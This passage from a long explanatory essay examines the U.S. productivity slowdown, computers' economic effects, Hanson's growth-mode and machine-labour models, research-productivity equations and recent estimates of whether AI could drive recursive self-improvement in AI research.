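Chad Syverson calculated the first four rates in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016). The last two are the Bureau's, from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Other series differ by a few tenths of a point because they cover different sectors or use revised data.

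By this measure, Zubrin was right that progress had slowed, but productivity grew quickly until 1973, about a decade after he said the slowdown began. The time inventions take to spread could explain the delay, since they raise output only when people use them.

Productivity growth also did not keep falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* gives 1.2 per cent a year for 1973–79, 1.4 per cent for 1979–90 and 1.5 per cent for 1990–95. When Zubrin wrote in 1994 that progress was slowing, productivity had been growing at a low but fairly steady rate for twenty years, and its growth was about to speed up.

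The slow periods look worse in percentages than in absolute terms. If productivity at the start of 1947 is set at 100, it rose by just under 4 points a year up to 1973, about 3.6 in 1974–94, almost 9 in 1995–2004 and about 5 in 2005–15. In points, the first slowdown was slight, and productivity rose faster during the second than in the post-war boom. Kurzweil could call this acceleration, but it is no particular reason to expect a singularity.

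These turning points are hard to recognise when they happen. In 1996, just as the revival was beginning, the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of 1.2 per cent a year until 2002. After the revival had ended, the *Economic Report of the President* (2007) calculated that living standards would double in about 23 years if productivity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.1 per cent.

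### Computers and the New Economy

In 1987, after American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years, Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." People came to call this Solow's paradox.

Part of the answer was that firms didn't own many computers. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers made up only about 2 per cent of the business capital stock. Even an excellent investment can't add much to national growth when it is such a small share of capital.

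After 1995 productivity growth almost doubled, and enthusiasts began to talk of a "New Economy". Robert Gordon of Northwestern University didn't believe in it. In a 1999 paper he argued that, after adjusting for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices, growth had sped up only in computer manufacturing, about 1 per cent of the economy. In 2000, with newer data, he accepted that the gains extended to durable manufacturing as a whole. But he found that total factor productivity growth had slowed in the other 88 per cent of the private economy, despite its heavy spending on computers.

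In his 2000 paper, Gordon also compared the New Economy with five groups of great inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and drugs, communications and entertainment, and running water with indoor plumbing. Crawford later used a similar list. Gordon thought computers had diminishing returns. Replacing a typewriter with a word processor saves a lot of retyping, but a word processor ten times as fast saves very little more, because the person using it can't think any faster. He also thought much of the internet duplicated things people could already do. An online bookshop takes customers from other bookshops, and office workers use the web to shop during working hours.

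The Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to growth in labor productivity, 1973–2008*, which adapts later calculations by Oliner and Sichel, provides a test. The figures are percentage points of growth a year:

| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Total factor productivity in industries that make information technology | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
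| Total factor productivity in other businesses | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Other capital, workers' skills and adjustments | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Between 1973–95 and 1995–2000, the two contributions from information technology together rose by 1.10 points, slightly more than the whole increase in productivity growth. The effect of computers was now visible in the productivity statistics. Gordon was right that the makers of information technology accounted for much of the revival, but the gains later spread well beyond them. After 2000, when the investment boom had collapsed, total factor productivity in other businesses grew more than twice as fast as it had in the late 1990s. These businesses may have been learning to use the computers they had already bought, or cutting costs after the crash.

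He was more accurate about how long the revival would last. Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, concluded in 2014 that about a decade of exceptional gains from information technology had ended and that trend productivity growth was back near its 1973–95 pace. CSLS's *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) attributes 60 to 65 per cent of the slowdown to slower growth in total factor productivity, so most of it did not come from weak investment.

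Paul Krugman made a bolder forecast in a June 1998 magazine article. He predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Enthusiasts based their case on the number of possible connections between users, which also underlies Hughes's argument on the Extropians list. Krugman replied that most people have nothing to say to each other. The number of internet users nevertheless rose about fivefold by 2005.

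His economic forecast was better than its reputation. Growth fell at about the time he named, and smartphones and social networks did not revive it over the next ten years. But information technology added about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s. Although the internet accounted for only part of that, no one has attributed a comparable effect to the fax machine.

### Forty years of electric motors

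The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for Solow's paradox in 1990, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed. David credited the spread of motors with roughly half of that acceleration.

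At first a factory owner would take out the steam engine and put in one large electric motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. This saved some fuel. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to crowd the machines around a shaft, so they could build on one floor, arrange the work in the order of production, and switch off one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and many of the old ones were still profitable. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of factory.

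The first commercial computers went on sale in 1951, so a similar delay of about forty years would end in the early 1990s. David deserves credit for anticipating the revival, since he published his paper five years before it. The parallel is weaker after the revival began, because electricity went on raising productivity for decades while the computer revival lasted about ten years. Syverson notes that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, and computers might also produce another.

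The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. In a 2026 speech, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed counted from Michael Faraday's experiments rather than Edison's power stations and got nearly a hundred years. An optimist who can choose the starting date can excuse almost any disappointing technology. David's account is useful mainly because it describes what factories had to change, and people can look for similar changes in later cases.

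### Whether the statisticians missed it

The other reply to Solow was that the growth had happened but the statistics had not captured it. Real output is spending divided by a price index. If a television costs the same as last year's but has a better picture, and the price index isn't adjusted for the improvement, measured output doesn't rise even though buyers get more for their money.

In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index was overstating inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed more than half of the error to new products and improvements in quality. William Nordhaus of Yale found a much larger error in the measured price of light. He measured the output of several light sources himself, including an ancient oil lamp, and calculated how long people had to work to pay for it. In 1800 a worker needed more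 than five hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours, which is a little more light than a 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. By 1992 that had fallen to less than half a second. Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall because they tracked the prices of candles, gas and electricity rather than the price of the light these produced. Nordhaus estimated that the indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly 1,000.

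These results are good evidence that growth was faster than people thought. They don't explain a slowdown unless the error got worse. Suppose official figures understate growth by *b*₁ points a year in 1947–73 and by *b*₂ points in 1974–94. The true slowdown is then

(2.7 + *b*₁) − (1.5 + *b*₂) = 1.2 − (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

If the error was 1.1 points a year in both periods, true growth fell from 3.8 to 2.6 per cent, a slowdown as large as the official one. To eliminate the slowdown, the error would have to be 1.2 points a year larger in the second period than in the first, and that increase alone exceeds the total error the Boskin Commission found. Gordon sat on that commission and still believed in the slowdown, having spent years documenting improvements that price indexes had missed in the decades after 1947. Nordhaus's example also supports the slowdown, since most of the fall in the price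 of light came before 1973. If the statistics missed more growth before 1973 than after it, the true slowdown was larger than the official one.

Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist who also sat on the commission, gave the best reason to think the error had grown. Statisticians can count tonnes of steel, but they struggle to measure the output of a bank or a hospital. He estimated that the reasonably measurable parts of the economy shrank from about half of output in 1947 to less than a third in 1990, a shift of about 18 per cent of output. If growth in the hard-to-measure part is understated by 2 points a year, the shift adds only about 0.4 points to the overall error, a third of the slowdown. The understatement would have to be nearly 7 points a year for the shift to explain all of it.

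People revived the argument for the slowdown after 2004, when so much of what was new on the internet was free. Syverson calculated that if growth had not slowed, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. He then looked for the missing money in four places:

- Other countries: At least two dozen other rich countries slowed down at around the same time. The slowdown was no larger in countries that made or used more information technology.
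- The internet's value to users: The largest estimate he found, which made generous assumptions about the value of people's time online, came to about a third of the missing output.
- The industries responsible: Labour productivity in digital industries would have had to rise by 363 per cent in eleven years.
- Incomes: If firms paid workers to make things they gave away, national income should exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the revival, and came from high profits rather than wages.

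Syverson did not think any one of these was conclusive, and later research has weakened the second the most. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want to give up various free services for a year. The median answer for search engines was over $17,000. But much of this value must predate the slowdown, because search engines were already popular in 2004. People would also have demanded a great deal to give up running water or electric light, and GDP never counted that value either. Statisticians had also adopted many of the Boskin Commission's recommendations before 2004, which should have reduced the measurement error just as growth fell.

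### Hanson and Finney on faster processors

On 7 September 1998, Hanson questioned Vinge's forecast using the growth of world output, a measure closely related to productivity. He read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the human brain's cycle speed stayed the same, and that much faster computers had done little to accelerate progress since then.

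Hal Finney replied the same day that many things affect progress, so powerful computers could still add to it. He said computing power was still small compared with human brainpower, and suggested that simulation tools are too primitive to matter much until they pass some threshold. He mentioned Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that could examine billions of positions, as an early example of what was coming.

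The first objection shows that progress can speed up without faster processors, but faster processors might still speed it up. The objection also applies only to processor speed. In the period Hanson described, the number of human brains rose from perhaps a million to well over a billion, and writing and trade connected them. Total thinking power, which Finney proposed was what mattered, had therefore been rising all along.

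The second objection looked sound in 1998. Productivity growth had revived about three years earlier, but economists could not yet be sure of the revival. The objection weakened when it later became clear that information technology had raised American productivity growth by about a percentage point. Still, Hanson had written "without much increase", and one point is a small gain from machines that had become many thousands of times faster since the 1960s. Growth fell back after 2004, at about the time the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising. The world's total computing power kept multiplying throughout the slowdown, however, so the slowdown does not clearly fit the claim that Hanson was attacking.

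Finney's idea that computers were too small a part of the total makes sense in growth accounting, where an input contributes its share of costs multiplied by its growth rate. If computers are 2 per cent of costs and the amount of computing grows by 30 per cent a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to growth. To add 10 points, they would have to be a third of all costs. But Finney compared computers with brains by raw processing power, not cost. If the price of computing falls as fast as the quantity rises, computers can have a million times the processing power of brains and still be 2 per cent of costs.

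Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also expected a singularity, gave a better answer on the list the next day. He found Finney's proportions too abstract. He wrote that making computers faster made no difference while they weren't intelligent, but would once they were. A being with the power of ten human brains might be enough, even if that was a trivial fraction of the world's total. This explains why decades of faster processors had so little effect. It also means that we can learn almost nothing from those decades about what intelligent machines would do, so the past record doesn't support his forecast either.

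Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. He imagined laboratories producing ideas much faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead and others holding back. Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. If so, producing ideas faster would not raise output much until people also got faster at using them. Even the two-year doubling time that Hanson was willing to consider for argument's sake would mean growth of 41 per cent a year, far outside anything in the productivity record.

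### Artificial intelligence in the figures

By 2026 computers were doing much that people in 1998 would have called thinking, and economists were looking for the effect on productivity. American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity*. Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.1 per cent. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the latest revised figures as 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025.

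This is a clear improvement on the 2010s, but AI may not be the cause. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. The increase in people changing jobs and starting businesses, which began during the pandemic, fits the timing better. He adds that AI could be contributing by now even if something else started the faster growth.

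Syverson also found that sectors in which more firms had adopted AI by 2025 tended to have larger productivity gains, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it, because retail productivity sped up a lot while few retailers used AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, though Syverson admits that excluding a sector because it doesn't fit is questionable. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found a similar pattern across industries. Industries with higher adoption tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the overall pickup, most of which came from a small set of industries.

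Total factor productivity grew by 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a period of high growth by the end of 2025. They got 57 per cent from labour productivity but only 21 per cent from total factor productivity. The gap suggests that workers had more equipment, including new data centres and software, but that firms had not become much better at using what they had. When they gave the model only data up to 1997, it produced similarly mixed signals, even though a boom had begun by then. Mixed signals therefore don't rule out a boom, although one earlier case can't show how often they come before one.

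Brynjolfsson was more confident. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw AI moving from experiment to practical use and had found a small group of firms or users who did weeks of work in hours. He still wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock had earlier developed a version of David's argument, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of output, and the firm then moves ten of them from production to redesigning its operations around AI. Measured output falls to 90, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the redesign later lets 100 workers make 115 units, measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, although the firm makes only 15 per cent more than it did at the start. In the three economists' work on earlier technologies, growth could be understated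 for well over a decade.

Weak figures now are equally compatible with a later boom and with no boom, so anyone who relies on the J-curve should be able to point to the reorganisation, as David could with factory buildings. Firms are spending on AI, but nobody yet knows how much of their other spending is the kind of investment that will pay off.

Hanson's second objection has held up well against these figures. The Bureau's productivity series covers almost the whole history of the electronic computer, and the 2.2 per cent growth since 2019 is almost the same as the 2.1 per cent average since 1947. Computers may have kept growth from falling as other sources of progress faded, but in that case much of the stagnation argument would be right.

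Finney's answer has not yet been properly tested, because he expected a large effect when machines did much of the world's problem-solving, and most firms still use them for only a small part of their work. Syverson estimates that if growth stays at 2.2 per cent for a decade instead of 1.5 per cent, GDP per head will be 7 per cent higher. That would be very welcome but far short of a singularity. Firms still have to retrain their staff and redesign their work before they gain much from AI, which is similar to the limit on absorbing ideas that Hanson described in 1998. Growth could rise much further if machines took over the retraining and redesign too.

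## Long-run growth, research effort and the replacement of human labour

Robin Hanson spent much of September 1998 asking believers in the singularity for a better argument. On the 27th, the day after Clark made his case for a slowdown, Hanson told the list that the argument he found strongest was one of his own. He argued that the time the world economy takes to double had fallen in a few large steps, and that another such step would bring faster growth than any in history. He gave this "substantial credence" but thought it left much uncertain, because nobody had a theory of why the next step should happen.

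### Growth in steps

Direct figures for world output go back only a century or two. For earlier times, Brad De Long had estimated output from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. Hanson took De Long's series, replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates from genetics, and tried to describe two million years with a handful of constant growth rates. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in May 2000, three were enough:

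| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The 6.3 years is shorter than the actual doubling time, which Hanson put at about 15 years, because the shift to industry was still incomplete in his model. His formula for combining the modes lets one replace another either suddenly or gradually. Farming replaced hunting quickly, but in the best fit industry took over so slowly that it would not outweigh the older mode until 2020.

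If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate". But the precision comes from three factors that happen to be close together, and one of them compares an economy with the size of animal brains, which he admitted were not directly comparable. Without that factor, the estimate rests on two transitions, which is very little evidence.

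Hanson's forecast also changed considerably. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) predicted in *Long-Run Growth Trends* a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 his forecast was about two weeks, and the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives a doubling time of days. In 2008 he restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, starting from the actual doubling time of 15 years and expecting a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. He wrote that output would then double in a week to a month, but that speed-up implies about three weeks to three months.

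The date is even less certain. When Hanson assumed that output doubles about as many times in every mode, he found that the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Under other assumptions, the change would come between 2067 and 2120. He tested the model on the past by using only data up to 1900. One version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he conceded that the data on hunting and early farming were "pretty poor".

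### World growth since the 1960s

Newer figures can also be used to check Hanson's model. Under its parameters for the three modes, world growth should have risen from about 4 per cent a year in 1960 to about 5.5 per cent in 2020, as the transition to industry was completed.

World output growth fell instead, from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s. In *Global Economic Prospects* (World Bank, 2025), the bank expected an average of 2.5 per cent for the 2020s, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. The World Bank (2026) forecast 2.6 per cent for 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the bank saw little chance of a turnaround before the 2030s. The world economy doubles in 14 years at 5 per cent growth and in 28 years at 2.5 per cent. The bank converts currencies at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives more weight to China and India, and by that measure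 output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is still slower than the 15-year doubling Hanson started from.

This counts against his account of the industrial mode, but it is little evidence about the next one. Hanson thought a new mode could grow inside the old economy for years while it was too small to affect the total. In his illustration, it raises world growth by less than 0.4 per cent of its usual rate in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If he was right, ordinary growth figures do little to rule out a coming new mode, but they aren't evidence for one either.

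Others see a single acceleration in the same history. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued that doubling times shrank along one curve until about 1960, and that output would have become infinite in the early twenty-first century if the trend had continued. Hanson had also tried such a curve, which reached infinity in 2004, but its average error was 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his three modes. In Alexander's explanation, which came largely from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, more people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and the cycle kept getting faster until couples began having fewer children than they could support. Machines kept output growing, but growth stopped accelerating because "tractors can't invent things".

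If Alexander is right, Zubrin dated the slowdown almost exactly but was wrong about its cause, which was too few births rather than the lack of a frontier. There are reasons to be careful with all of these curves. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, had systematically measured how well the models fit. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, and thought nobody could be sure whether this one was different.

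### Labour as the scarce input

Hanson still had to explain what would cause the next step. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), an essay he had written that June, he argued that most inventions could not, because production needs many inputs at once and making one much cheaper soon turns the others into bottlenecks. Even nearly free electricity would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. To speed up the whole economy quickly, a technology would have to make almost every kind of capital more productive, and none had yet done so. At the time, he expected very fast growth only from the accumulation of all new technologies, in roughly a century and a half.

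In his reply to Clark in late September, Hanson guessed that the labour force holds back economic growth because it can only grow as fast as the population. He thought AI and uploads (human brains copied into computers) would remove this limit, and growth might then depend on how fast computer hardware improves. He added that someone should formalise the argument, and three days later he announced that he had done it himself, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998).

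The fuller paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is output, A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L consists of people until machines can do human jobs, after which anyone can add to L by buying a computer.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the population growing by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. The growth rates then work out as follows:

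- With human labour only: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year
- With machine labour: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year

At 45 per cent, output doubles every 18 months. The economy grows ten times as fast without any faster invention, since general technology improves by only 1 per cent a year in both cases. Cheap computers had very little effect when they made up 2 per cent of the formula, but now they also take over labour's 25 per cent.

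The result depends heavily on that price trend. If computer prices halved every seven years, the formula would give growth of 16 per cent a year. If they stopped falling, it would give about 4.3 per cent, the same as before machines could do human work. Hanson also considered what happens if people insist on human beings for some jobs. If humans kept a fifth of labour's share, the doubling time would lengthen from 18 months to 27.

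He defended these numbers by citing a projection of historical trends, with a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and that date has passed without any such change.

Economists have since built many models in which machines replace labour, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that they typically predict explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such predictions balance on a knife edge. If doubling the inputs slightly more than doubles output, growth runs off to infinity, and if it slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually settles down. That is a fair complaint about forecasts of infinite growth, but it doesn't apply to Hanson's 45 per cent. His exponents add up to 0.77, so he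 had already assumed that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. (When he let technology improve with experience instead, he did run into a knife edge. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to make growth accelerate without end.)

His choice of labour is also easier to defend than most candidates. In IEEE Spectrum he noted that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the price of the capital used in manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. The bottlenecks he had described in June could still limit growth, since an economy full of cheap workers also needs land, energy and raw materials.

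### The research equation

Hanson's model takes the improvement of technology as given. To find out whether progress itself would speed up or slow down, economists use an equation for how research produces it:

dA/dt = δS^λA^φ

The left side is how much technology, A, improves in a given time. S is research effort, and δ is a constant. The two exponents do most of the work:

- λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is smaller, some of them duplicate each other's work.
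- φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help, as when a better microscope leads to new biology. If φ is negative, the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A = δS^λA^(φ−1). Some influential growth models of the early 1990s assumed that λ and φ both equal 1. A then drops out, leaving g_A = δS, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and five times as many researchers produce growth five times as fast.

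Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared this with the record in 1995. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by the late 1980s. Productivity growth had not risen at all. Jones concluded that φ must be less than 1, and he worked out what that implies. For g_A to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(φ−1) falls, so λg_S = (1 − φ)g_A. This gives the long-run growth rate:

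g_A = λg_S / (1 − φ)

Here g_S is the growth rate of research effort. A country that increases its number of researchers only once gets a temporary burst of progress. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, it has to keep adding researchers indefinitely. Jones's finding therefore offers a different answer to Zubrin's puzzle about population, because more people can produce more inventions each year while the percentage rate of innovation still falls.

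### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for the same pattern within particular fields. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

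Their best-known case is Moore's law. Chip density had grown by about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but sustaining that rate in 2014 took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year. They also found falling productivity in crop-yield and medical research. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth had fallen by almost half, so research productivity was about 41 times lower, a fall of roughly 5 per cent a year.

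One objection is that the calculation uses percentages rather than absolute gains. Counting transistors added per researcher reverses the result for Moore's law, because density rose more than a millionfold while research effort rose only 18-fold. The aggregate figure changes much less. Total factor productivity roughly tripled over the period, so even in absolute terms each unit of research effort produced less than a tenth as much improvement as in the 1930s.

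A weakness of the aggregate estimate is its reliance on total factor productivity. The independent researcher Alexey Guzey and his co-authors argued in 2021 that nobody should use it to measure innovation. Italy's total factor productivity, for example, was lower in 2019 than in 2000, although the country had not lost technological knowledge. The case studies avoid this problem because they measure physical quantities such as crop yields and chip density. But researchers in a field work on more than one thing. A chip company also spends research money on saving power and designing new products, and if such work made up a growing share of its research, measuring density alone would understate its researchers' productivity.

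Economists also can't tell from the data whether ideas have become harder to find or researchers are increasingly duplicating each other's work, because the growth rates of technology and research effort determine only the ratio λ / (1 − φ). This hardly matters for forecasting growth, since only the ratio appears in the formula.

Setting λ to 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimated 1 − φ at about 3 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for Moore's law. Ideas seem to get harder to find in both, but much more slowly for chips. This helps explain how hardware could keep improving at its old pace, as Vinge expected, while total factor productivity growth slowed.

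### Progress with human researchers only

With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, technology grows a third as fast as research effort. Growth of 2 per cent a year then needs research effort to rise by 6 per cent a year, doubling about every 12 years. Research effort can keep rising at this rate for a long time while researchers are rare. Today about one American worker in a hundred does research. If the workforce stayed the same size and the number of researchers grew by 6 per cent a year, every worker would be a researcher in about eighty years.

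Now suppose recruitment slows to 3 per cent a year. Technology growth falls slowly from 2 per cent towards 1 per cent, reaching about 1.4 per cent after twenty years and 1.1 per cent after fifty. If research effort stops growing, technology growth, g, follows 1/g = 50 + 3t, with t in years. It drops to 1 per cent after about 17 years and to 0.5 per cent after fifty, by which time technology is nearly 60 per cent better than at the start.

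A slowdown of this kind would look much like the one Zubrin and Clark described. Laboratories would be as busy as ever, and technology would still improve every year, but more slowly. This could happen without a closed frontier or an end of science, though regulation or bad luck could make it worse. The slowdown also wouldn't correct itself, because the population cannot grow by 6 per cent a year, and better technology does little to change that.

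### When technology supplies the researchers

AI could change this because better technology would then produce more research effort. Suppose the relation is S = cA^θ, where c is a constant and θ is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. Putting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δc^λA^(λθ+φ)

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λθ+φ−1). If λθ + φ is less than 1, growth slows as technology improves. If it equals 1, growth is steady. Only if it is greater than 1 does each improvement make the next one come faster.

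With λ = 1 and φ = −2 (the same as 1 − φ = 3), θ has to be greater than 3. Starting from growth of 2 per cent a year, the equation gives these results:

| θ | λθ + φ | Growth rate after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (research effort is constant) | −2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 4%, and infinite after 100 years |
| 4 | 2 | Infinite |

The last two rows mean only that growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it, since nothing real becomes infinite. The rows above them are more instructive. With θ = 1, progress slows even though research effort grows in step with technology and machines contribute more research every year. Good's intelligence explosion requires that progress not slow under these conditions.

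The amount of feedback needed for a runaway depends on the field. Bloom's estimate for Moore's law would put the threshold at θ = 0.2 instead of 3. A runaway could therefore begin in a field where ideas get harder to find slowly, long before one was possible in the whole economy.

### Estimates for AI research

This feedback is easiest to look for in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate it from published figures. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing power.

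They proceeded in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the researchers and experimental computing power behind it. The ratio λ / (1 − φ) is therefore about 1, compared with a third for the whole economy.
2. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
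3. For the feedback to sustain itself, one extra point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate how close the field was to self-sustaining acceleration, they compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which puts θ at a little under 0.6. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required θ to exceed 1, which corresponds to a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

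Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high because it came from the engineers' own impressions. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey they cite, would lower the return to about 4 per cent a point. But averaging over the whole period could hide a recent rise. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, the return was about 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

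The threshold itself is no firmer. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, and each implies a different threshold if research inputs triple every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ / (1 − φ) | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest of these estimates, from February 2026, even the 9 per cent return would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress didn't speed up to match, the threshold would be higher. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose"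 and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other researchers have asked what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. A fixed stock of chips could then run twice as many AI researchers whenever the algorithms became twice as efficient. That makes θ at least 1, so the outcome depends on whether λ / (1 − φ) exceeds 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio. The central estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is exactly 1, which leaves the outcome unresolved.

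Even if feedback is strong enough for growth to take off, the growth might not last. If training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them, making that one ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45 per cent. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total by 50 per cent. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where people can easily check the results. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect. This is the bottleneck argument from Hanson's June essay, applied to a single industry.

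In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Several prominent researchers had observed that agents were making only the easy improvements. METR tested this on a contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1 per cent gain had taken very roughly 16 hours of human work. That adds up to about 5,600 hours, or three years' work for one person. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small further gains.

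## Whether a slowdown would rule out a singularity

People in the 1990s had two different reasons to expect a singularity. Kurzweil and Broderick relied on what can be called the trend argument:

1. Technological progress has been speeding up for centuries.
2. The trend will continue.
3. Progress will therefore become extremely fast, and superhuman intelligence will be one of its products.

If the stagnation argument is correct, the first premise has been false since about the 1960s. Someone could still predict that acceleration will resume, but they would need a reason other than the trend.

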